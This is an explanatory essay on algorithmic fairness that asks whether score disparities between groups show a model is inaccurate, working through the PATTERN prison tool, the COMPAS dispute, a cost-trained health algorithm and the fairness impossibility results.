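# Measurement error or true group difference: whether disparities show that a model is inaccurate

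## What the dispute is about

Predictive models now score people in criminal justice, lending, medicine, hiring and education, estimating, for example, how likely a prisoner is to face a new arrest or a borrower is to default. Average scores very often differ between social groups. A disparity is any such gap, whatever its cause, in the scores, the decisions based on them, the error rates or the recorded outcomes. The dispute is over what a disparity shows about the model. The gap may come from measurement error, or the groups may really differ in what the model is meant to predict, in which case an accurate model would have to show a gap.

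### A prison risk score

The US federal prison system uses a risk score called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). It adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history and conduct in prison, and sorts prisoners into four risk levels. Prisoners in the lower two levels can earn up to fifteen days of credit towards early release for a month of approved programmes, while everyone else can earn at most ten. The general version of the score predicts whether a person will return to federal custody or have a new arrest within three years of release.

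Consultants to the Justice Department checked PATTERN against people who left prison in fiscal year 2019, before the tool came into use, by working out in retrospect what each person would have scored. Their results are in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Among Black men, 59.1 percent landed in the higher two levels; among white men, 38.0 percent did. Per 1,000 men in each group, the published percentages come out roughly like this ("flagged" means the higher two levels, and "new arrest" includes a return to custody):

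| Per 1,000 men released | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 387 | 272 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 204 | 108 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 113 | 160 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 296 | 460 |
| All flagged | 591 | 380 |
| All with a new arrest | 500 | 432 |

There are two competing explanations for the difference between 591 and 380. One is that the Black men in this cohort were on average more likely to reoffend, partly because they were younger, and that the score reflects this. Of the Black men, 12.0 percent were over 50, compared with 28.6 percent of the white men. The other explanation is that police arrest Black men more readily for the same conduct. That gives them longer criminal records, which raise their scores, and also makes them more likely to be arrested again after release, which makes the high scores look accurate.

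The score's inputs give some support to both accounts. Age does not depend on policing, but criminal history partly reflects what police and courts did, and only 12.1 percent of the Black men had one criminal history point or none, compared with 33.2 percent of the white men. The National Institute of Justice leaves the question open, calling it "often difficult (or impossible)" to tell genuine group differences from systemic bias.

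### The vocabulary

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought into computer science social scientists' long-standing distinction between a construct and its measurement. A construct is something one wants to know but cannot observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's offending. Model builders use a recorded outcome in its place, called the proxy label. For PATTERN, the construct is offending after release and the proxy label is a new arrest. Police never trace some crimes to the people who committed them, and they arrest some people who did nothing. A proxy label has label bias if its mismatch with the construct differs in size or direction between groups.

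A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. The table gives recorded base rates of 50.0 percent for Black men and 43.2 percent for white men. The true base rates, the shares who actually offended, are unknown.

Several standard yardsticks can be read off the same table:

- Demographic parity requires that the model flag both groups at equal rates. PATTERN does not (591 against 380).
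- The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who do not have the outcome. For Black men it is 204 out of 500, or 41 percent; for white men, 108 out of 568, or 19 percent.
- The false negative rate is the share not flagged among people who do have it, here 23 percent for Black men and 37 percent for white men. Equalised odds requires both error rates to match across groups, and neither does.
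- Calibration means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. PATTERN falls short here too. At the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have a new arrest, so the tool overstated their risk relative to white men's.

The best-known dispute in this field arose because two groups judged the same risk score by different measures. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, argued that COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida, was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's supporting analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, found a false positive rate of 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, used the same data to argue that COMPAS was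 close to calibrated. Among defendants with a low score, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants were arrested again. The corresponding figures were 56 and 53 percent for a medium score, and 75 and 73 percent for a high score.

These levels are probably too high, because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had inflated the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. The two findings are compatible because an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards when base rates differ.

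All of these measures judge a prediction right or wrong by comparing it with the label. A "false positive" in the PATTERN table is a flagged man with no new arrest, and some of those 204 men may well have offended without getting caught. If offending is what matters, the predictions for those who did were right, but the table still counts them as errors.

### Three links

A gap in scores between groups can arise because the groups behave differently, because their behavior is recorded differently, or because the model fits some groups less well than others.

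The population link concerns the construct itself. If one group really offends more or learns less, the gap exists before anyone measures it. A difference that is real in this sense may come from poverty, bad schools or past injustice, and it need not be innate or permanent.

Errors can also enter when the outcome is recorded. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two standard examples: police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black Americans, and doctors underdiagnose patients who have poor access to care. The bias can vary even within one set of records. According to *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement matters little for violent-crime arrests, but there is reason to think that the chance of arrest for a given lower-level offence differs by race, and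 lower-level offences make up most arrests. The Bureau of Prisons announced in 2023 that it would try to develop a measure of reconviction to replace rearrest, which might remove part of PATTERN's problem, though convictions are also records that institutions produce.

The last link is how well the model fits whatever label it has. PATTERN's results for women show a clear failure here. Black women in the 2019 cohort were rearrested less often than white women (26.6 against 34.2 percent), but slightly more of them fell into the two highest risk levels (21.0 against 19.6 percent). This misfit is evident without any theory of policing, because the scores conflict with the tool's own label, new arrests. Misfit can also run in the other direction. PATTERN's separate score for violent crime understated Black men's rate of new violent arrests, relative to white men with the same score, by about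 5 percentage points.

The National Institute of Justice calls a difference in how groups spread across risk levels "differential impact" and a difference in outcomes at the same score "differential prediction". It counts only differential prediction as a form of racial bias in the tool. This is a sensible way to audit fit, but it doesn't separate differences in the population from differences in how outcomes are recorded. Flores and colleagues don't separate them either when they say that differences in rearrest rates describe "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system", and not bias in the assessment. They are correct about fit, but the dispute is over how much of the difference comes from the defendants and how much from the justice system.

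### Two senses of "inaccurate"

"The model is inaccurate" can mean either that the model predicts its label badly or that it is wrong about the construct the label is meant to measure. Anyone with the records can check the first. The records alone cannot show the second, because their accuracy is in doubt.

A model can predict its label accurately and still mismeasure the construct that the label stands for. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a score that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The construct was need for care, and the label was the cost of care. Patients with poor access to doctors incur lower costs for the same illness, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still misjudge need. Researchers found that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs were not in comparable health, and that only 18 percent of the patients picked were Black.

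*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) works through the pure case, a model that makes no error at all about a biased label. Call the true label Y and the error in recording it B. The model sees only Y + B, and predicts it as well as the available features allow. For applications from men and women, the gap between the scores of male-presenting and female-presenting applications is then

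gap with the true label + (average B for men − average B for women) × (how far the features give away gender).

Bias in the label affects the scores only to the extent that the features reveal the group. If nobody could guess gender from an application, the added term in this formula would be zero. The gap "with the true label" may not be zero, so even an error-free label does not guarantee equal scores.

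In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Butcher and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the difference between the two senses for arrests. They compared the scores that four risk tools then in use gave to Black and white people with similar arrest records. Black people scored 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher. The researchers then estimated how many offences never led to an arrest in each demographic group, and matched people on their estimated crimes instead. The gap grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. These larger figures are only as reliable as the estimates of unseen crime, which are partly synthetic. Still, they show how a tool can look nearly even-handed when people are matched on arrests and much less so when they are matched on offending.

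Agreement between tools is weak evidence that they are accurate. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but that this would be falsely reassuring because all the tools would share the same flaw. Accuracy on the label also does not guarantee that using a model does any good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that deployed systems sometimes fail to improve people's health, schooling or job prospects even when the models do well on their training data.

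### Random error and error that differs by group

All measurement contains error, so the presence of error alone doesn't show whether a measured difference between groups is real. That requires knowing whether the error is related to group membership.

Jacobs and Wallach explain this with height. If you measure someone many times with an unbiased ruler, each reading will be slightly too high or too low, but the errors cancel and the average approaches the true height. The errors in heights from dating profiles don't cancel, because men and women both exaggerate, and men do it more often and by more. Averaging a million profiles would therefore give a very precise but wrong estimate of the height gap between men and women.

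Error affects yes-or-no records a little differently. Suppose clerks enter one outcome in ten wrongly, at random, for two groups whose true rates are 50 and 40 percent. The recorded rates become 50 and 42 percent, so the random error shrinks the gap. Suppose instead that both groups offend at 40 percent, but police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other. The records then show rates of 30 and 20 percent, even though the true rates are equal. With other numbers, error that differs between groups could hide a real gap or reverse it.

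Equal random error cannot create a gap in recorded outcomes between groups that are the same to begin with. Anyone who blames such a gap on mismeasurement therefore has to show how the error differs by group. However, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training a model on error-prone labels produces systematic bias even when the individual errors follow no pattern.

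### Four positions

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about what to conclude from a disparity. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat strong disparities as a signal that something has gone wrong. They consider that signal enough to presume that the decision-maker must disclose more about its system, though the decision-maker may rebut the presumption. Flores and colleagues hold that gaps in average scores mostly reflect real differences, and that a group's higher scores are not a sign of bias if the group is also arrested at higher rates. Others say that the records alone cannot show whether a difference is real, because a real difference and a biased record can produce the same data. Some argue that even a real difference may be the wrong basis for deciding what happens to a person.

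## The case that disparities signal mismeasurement

Labels usually come from records that institutions made for their own purposes, such as billing patients, testing pupils or hiring people. If an institution treats groups differently, its records will differ between groups even where the people do not. On this view, an unexplained gap should therefore count as evidence against the measurement before it counts as a fact about the population. Some proponents assume that groups are equal on the construct (the "we're all equal" assumption), but the argument can also be made without that assumption, by placing the burden of proof on those who claim that the gap reflects a true difference.

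Mismeasurement can begin in medical records. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, vary in accuracy between racial groups because of differences in skin. Diagnoses also vary with the clinician's judgement and with what the clinic can afford to investigate.

Past audits support this suspicion. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, collects cases in which a model predicted something other than what its builders intended. Amazon's recruiting model penalised applications from women's colleges. St George's Medical School trained an admissions model on its own earlier decisions, and the model screened out women and racial minorities. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find benefit fraud but used as its label whether a claim contained an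 inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. Investigators later found disparities in the model's errors by age, disability and other characteristics.

A list like this shows that faulty labels occur, but not what share of gaps they explain. Faults attract publicity, and the list leaves out every gap that proved real when examined.

Experiments give a better reason to suspect the label before other parts of the data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, researchers deliberately corrupted training data and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. One model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000. The share of high earners it correctly identified was 8 percentage points higher among men than among women. Removing 80 percent of the women from the training data raised that gap only to 9 points, but relabelling 20 percent of the high-earning women as low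 earners raised it to 21. In the COMPAS data, however, even the most extreme relabelling made no significant difference. The researchers also knew which fault they had introduced, whereas an auditor has to infer an unknown cause from a gap that many causes could produce.

Jacobs and Wallach openly reason backward from a disparity to mismeasurement when they discuss teacher ratings. Many US school districts use EVAAS, a commercial model that estimates a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. It consistently gave lower ratings to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and pupils still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach grant that the better teachers may have chosen to work elsewhere, but they think it "far more likely" that the ratings reflect social bias and structural inequality.

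The model's design makes this plausible. The model treats a pupil's test score as the district average plus the effects of present and past teachers, so anything else that holds pupils back at a poor school can lower the teacher's rating. But Jacobs and Wallach have no separate measure of how good the teachers at those schools were. They mention a New York teacher whose rating jumped from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year. A jump that large seriously undermines the ratings in general, but random instability does not explain a gap between groups.

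### A health score trained on costs

The best evidence for this view comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the cost-trained score mentioned earlier, which was used to pick patients for care-management programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million Americans a year. Unlike most outside auditors, the researchers had the model's inputs, scores and label, all linked to the patients' medical records.

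The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The model used a year of insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race) to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. For the programme, the hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

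At the same score, the Black patients were sicker than the white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Yet the model predicted its label, cost, well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

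*Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) attributes racial gaps in US health spending mainly to socioeconomic status and access to insurance. Everyone in the sample studied by Obermeyer and colleagues was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap there. They suggest that transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients may contribute. They cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

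The larger of the study's two estimates of how much the label mattered for selection comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly swapped a healthier white patient just above the threshold for a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two marginal patients were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No real model could achieve this, because the swaps used the patients' actual health in the year that the score was meant to predict.

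For the other estimate they trained three new models in the same way and changed only the label. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 percent:

| Label | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
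| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so comparing them on overall accuracy would have given little reason to prefer one.

Doctors did not correct the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random.

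The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The case has since become a standard test case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* used it to study how the choice of risk factors, as well as the choice of label, affects who gets care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used it to test AEquity, a method for detecting a distorted label early. The method could identify the least biased of the three labels in the table from 1,024 patient records, about 3 percent of those available.

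The most informative follow-up, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), splits the original disparity in two. It re-audits a synthetic copy of the patient records, which Obermeyer and colleagues released because the originals are confidential. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness and, without using race, sorted the patients into "pockets" of people with a similar medical outlook. They found no detectable error overall, but the score predicted too little illness in the sickest pockets, which held a third of the patient-years, and too much in the others.

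The score understated illness for both races in that sickest third. Black patients were over-represented there, so part of the disparity comes from an error that affects very sick patients of both races. But Modenesi and colleagues still found a gap between Black and white patients within that third, and correcting the general error would not necessarily close that gap.

### Running cost through the validity tests

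Jacobs and Wallach argue that checks borrowed from social science can reveal problems with a label like cost when it is used to measure the need for care. They distinguish reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree, from construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to. Validity is a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects. Cost does well on some of these and badly on others.

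*Face validity* is simple plausibility. Sick people cost more, so cost passes.

A measure has *content validity* if it covers the construct and nothing else. We can see without any data that cost lacks it, because cost reflects access to care as well as health.

A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with already validated measures of the same construct. Cost seems to have it, since it correlates strongly with illness. But agreement with other risk tools would be weak evidence of validity, because when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used ones, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

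*Discriminant validity* requires that a measure correlate with other things only as much as the constructs themselves are related. Jacobs and Wallach think cost fails this test because only 18 percent of the selected patients were Black, a smaller share than one would expect given the large racial differences in Americans' health.

*Predictive validity* concerns whether the measure predicts related facts that did not go into it. Predicted cost should go along with equal health at equal scores, whatever the patient's race, and it doesn't. (*Hypothesis validity*, whether the measure supports well-established claims about the construct, overlaps with this so much that some traditions merge the two.)

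*Consequential validity* covers the effects of using the measure. In this case, sicker Black patients missed out on places that went to healthier white patients.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* disputes that these checks would have worked. It argues that a conventional validity evaluation would have found cost to be a well-measured indicator of health care *use* and cleared the model. That is probably true if the evaluator took use as the construct, but an evaluator who chose need would have found a problem when checking content validity. The tests can therefore expose a bad label only after someone has specified what the label is supposed to measure.

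Coston turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The auditor names one or more outcomes that the model may legitimately predict, such as grades or later employment, and one that it must not, such as race. The auditor then recalibrates the score for each outcome and compares the prediction errors. The model passes only if it predicts every legitimate outcome better than the forbidden one. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failure is inconclusive because the test guards mainly against passing a bad model.

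This approach is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to choose a fairness metric or decide how large a gap is tolerable. Developers often respond to a gap in a fairness metric by adjusting the model until the gap shrinks, but if they cannot establish validity, Coston wants them to reconsider the choice of label, or even whether the outcome is suitable for prediction at all. However, the test would probably not have flagged the cost label. Black patients' scores averaged the 52nd percentile and white patients' the 50th, so the score carried very little information about race.

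### Error profiles as evidence

Cofone and Strandburg reach a similar suspicion by looking at incentives. In their account, a company or agency that scores people acts as an agent of the public but bears only some of the consequences of its mistakes. Mistakes bring complaints mostly when they affect influential people, so an organisation that saves effort will tend to save it on people with little influence. This will show up as a difference between groups in the rates of false positives and false negatives, which Cofone and Strandburg call the error profile.

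Errors can differ between groups in two ways. Sometimes a system is wrong more often for one group. For example, a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time overall might be wrong for 3 percent of one group and 35 percent of another. In other systems, such as COMPAS, the groups have similar total error rates, but mistakes more often harm one group and benefit the other. Cofone and Strandburg say this pattern "strongly suggests" a problem in the system's design.

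They accept that there can be innocent reasons, such as less data on one group, so their presumption in favour of disclosure is rebuttable. When nobody knows the error rates, they hold that a marked difference in outcomes between groups can support the presumption by itself and shift the burden.

The argument is hard to use for detecting mismeasurement because the true errors are usually unknown. Cofone and Strandburg define errors as departures from the right decision, but they concede that decision-makers rarely know what that was. In practice, people compute error rates from the labels in training or test data. Suppose that 40 people in each of two groups need care, but the records show all 40 in one group and only 20 in the other. A model that reproduces the records perfectly makes no recorded errors in either group, so the two error profiles are identical, but it still misses half of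 the people in need in the second group. Cofone and Strandburg think it reasonable to call a system unbiased when the profiles match, but that holds only if errors are measured against the truth.

Different base rates can produce the COMPAS pattern even when the label has no errors and the developers were careful, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of a bad design. Cofone and Strandburg could fairly answer that their presumption leads only to disclosure, and that a decision-maker with a good explanation loses little by giving it.

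### What the disparity revealed in the cost case

The health score is the view's best example, but selection rates alone would not have revealed its fault. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those automatically selected, so roughly 4.5 percent of Black patient-years were above the threshold, compared with 2.8 percent of white ones. An auditor who compared these rates would have concluded that the tool, if anything, favoured Black patients. The 18 percent share that Jacobs and Wallach find suspicious looks low only to someone who already knows that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20 for white patients.

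A second measure of health, the count of chronic conditions, revealed the problem with the label because it was independent of billing. The count includes only diagnosed conditions, but Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so the records probably missed more of their illness. That would make the true gap in health at equal scores larger than the measured one. The laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, support the same conclusion. This is strong evidence of label bias, much stronger than anything available for the teacher ratings.

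The correction in the field's most famous demonstration of label bias is even harder to reconcile with a rule that reads disparities as mismeasurement. Changing the label made selection more unequal. Black patients' share of the top group rose from 14.1 percent, fairly close to their overall share of patients, to 26.7 percent, more than double their overall share. This is an improvement only because Black patients in the sample really were in worse health, a difference the cost label had partly hidden. Someone who assumed equal health would have blamed the second model's label and kept the first model.

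Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that a disparity was still the reason to look. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Without that knowledge and the growing worry about racial gaps in algorithms, probably no one would have taken the trouble to link risk scores to blood tests. A false alarm also does little harm if it only leads to a check.

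That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than the one the view began with, because a reason to look for mismeasurement is not yet evidence of it. The kind of disparity that prompts the search also matters. The known gap was in spending *at equal need*, so it already involved a second measure of the construct. The raw gap in selection rates pointed the wrong way, and an auditor who waited for a worrying one would never have investigated. To catch other labels like cost, auditors should compare scores with a second measure even where selection rates look fine. This is fairly easy in hospitals, which keep blood test results as well as bills, but police forces have no comparable record of the crimes they never detected.

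## The case that disparities reflect real differences

The corrected health score picked more Black patients because the Black patients at that hospital were sicker. Whenever an outcome really is more common in one group, an accurate model will flag a larger share of that group. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 300 of every 1,000 in another. A perfect model flags exactly those people, so it makes no mistakes but misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. To flag 400 people in each group, it would have to clear 100 people in the first group who will reoffend and flag 100 in the second who won't.

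Real models make mistakes, and when base rates differ between groups, it follows arithmetically that their error rates will generally differ too. People who hold this view conclude that a sound model would produce unequal flag rates and unequal error rates wherever the groups really differ, so neither gap shows that a model is inaccurate.

### Why error rates follow base rates

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation that relates a group's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) to its base rate (p) and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

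In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. (If 60 percent of flags are correct, that means 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones.) Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate. N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

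Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 percent of the model's flags are correct and it misses 40 percent of the people who reoffend. If the base rate is 50 percent, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 40 percent. If the base rate is 30 percent, it is 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6, or about 17 percent. Per 1,000 people, the model wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who won't reoffend in the first group and 120 of the 700 in the second. A person who won't reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

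The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it applies to a judge's intuitive predictions as much as to software. If base rates differ between groups, then positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate can't all be equal across the groups, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their first condition is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that 30 percent of the people who score 30 percent have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't have it also get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only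 if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

A short proof starts from a fact that *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) treats as the essential intuition: a calibrated score's average within a group equals the group's base rate. Suppose that people with the outcome have the same average score, x, in each group, and that people without it have the same average score, y, in each group. Then each group's base rate, p, must satisfy p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x + y) = y. For given x and y, only one value of p solves this, so the base rates are equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0.

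Requiring a score to meet the three conditions only roughly doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that any such score must be close to one of the two exceptions. The equal-base-rate exception is also less useful than it sounds, since the guaranteed way to meet the conditions in that case is to give everyone the same score.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* points out, however, that a score can be calibrated in each group and still have equal error rates at one particular cut-off. Suppose that people in the group with a 50 percent base rate score either 80 or 20 percent, and people in the group with a 30 percent base rate score either 63 or 10 percent. If half of the first group and 38 percent of the second get their group's higher score, the scores are calibrated in both groups (up to rounding), and flagging everyone above 50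 percent gives false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent in both. But a flag is correct 80 percent of the time in the first group and 63 percent in the second.

Nothing makes real scores fit such a pattern, and ordinary training tends to move them away from it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, proved that in many settings a model trained only for accuracy will be calibrated by group. The closer it comes to the best achievable prediction, the more strongly it violates equal error rates and demographic parity. Some philosophers have instead tried to weaken the conditions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, proposed a requirement called Spanning, which every calibrated score meets and which can hold together with equalised odds in nontrivial cases.

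### COMPAS, 2016

The theorems grew out of an argument over COMPAS. ProPublica published its finding of bias in May 2016, and in July Northpointe, the company that sold the score, replied. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* (Northpointe later took the name Equivant) objected that ProPublica had relied on statistics that ignored the different base rates of Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own counts, which treat every score above "low" as a flag, contain the main evidence for both sides:

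| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica pointed to the last two rows, while Northpointe pointed to the predictive values, which showed that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and if anything slightly more reliable for Black defendants. The two sides also argued about samples and methods. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica denied that it had manipulated the data to make COMPAS look less accurate. But agreeing on samples would not have settled their main dispute, which was over which measure to use.

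The false positive rate was 1.9 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Putting the table into Chouldechova's equation splits this ratio into three factors. The higher base rate among Black defendants accounts for a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, against 52 percent of the white defendants who did, which accounts for a factor of 1.38. Its slightly better predictive value for Black defendants multiplies the ratio by 0.85. These factors are approximate because the processing error that Barenstein described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* makes both base rates too high.

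The gap narrows but remains when one compares similar people. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior record and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72, so age and criminal history can't explain the whole gap. That doesn't refute the base-rate explanation, since rearrest rates could still differ between Black and white defendants who look alike on those four factors, and COMPAS also asks about matters such as housing and work.

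To equalise the false positive rates while keeping 59 percent of flags correct, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70 percent of the Black defendants who went on to a new arrest, instead of 28 percent. But unequal rates can harm people who are not rearrested, even when the gap is arithmetically unavoidable. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives flagged people the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences are a year apart, then among defendants who are not rearrested, Black defendants serve on average 11 weeks more than white defendants.

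### One threshold, two groups

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start with the decision that a risk estimate informs. Suppose the benefit of preventing a violent crime is four times the harm of detaining someone before trial. Then a judge should detain everyone whose risk of committing such a crime is above 25 percent and release everyone below that, regardless of group.

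In a hypothetical example, each person has either a 20 or a 60 percent risk of offending, and the judge knows each person's risk exactly and detains everyone at 60 percent. In one group of 1,000, half the people are at the higher risk. The judge detains these 500, including 200 who would not have offended, which is a third of the group's 600 non-offenders. In another group of 1,000, only 200 people are at the higher risk. The judge detains them, including 80 who would not have offended, which is 11 percent of the group's 720 non-offenders. The false positive rate is three times as high in the first group, even though every risk estimate is correct and the judge applies the same rule to everyone.

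Error rates depend on how risk is distributed across a whole group, which creates the problem of infra-marginality. If a judge discriminated by using a lower threshold for one group, the effect would appear among people whose risk is near the threshold, but error rates also count everyone far from it. A higher false positive rate may mean that a group faces a stricter standard or just that more of its members are high-risk, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

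Corbett-Davies and Goel applied this to the Broward County data, with rearrest for violent crime as the outcome (21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants). Their model ranked people about equally well in both groups. Given one person who was rearrested for violent crime and one who was not, it assigned the first a higher risk 76 percent of the time among Black defendants and 75 percent among white defendants. Its false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants. The researchers could equalise the rates by grouping high-risk and low-risk Black defendants together, but the model then ranked pairs of Black defendants correctly only 57 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. Because the gap in false positive rates can close as the model gets worse, it is a poor test of the model's accuracy.

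A less destructive fix is to use a different threshold for each group. To equalise false positive rates, a judge would detain white defendants above a risk of 17 percent but Black defendants only above 31 percent. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but only this order fits its conclusion that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.) The judge would jail some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same risk, and if violent crime mostly harms the offender's own community, this leniency would mostly harm Black neighbourhoods.

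Ignoring a difference between groups can also make a model inaccurate. Broward County used the same COMPAS score for men and women. Among defendants who scored seven out of ten, more than 60 percent of the men reoffended, compared with less than half of the women. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A judge who relied on the score alone would have detained women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men who were released.

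A calibrated score can still be used to discriminate, as Corbett-Davies and Goel make clear. A bank that wanted to turn away Black applicants could score everyone by postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poor areas. The case for real differences therefore requires a model that is calibrated and also uses the relevant information that is available.

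### Coins and rooms

All the examples so far involve unequal base rates. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that error rates can differ without any unfairness even when base rates are equal. Everyone in the example gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The algorithm reads the label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 50 percent. No better prediction is possible, and the room plays no part in it. Now suppose the coins happen to fall like this, and land exactly as often as their labels predict:

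| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

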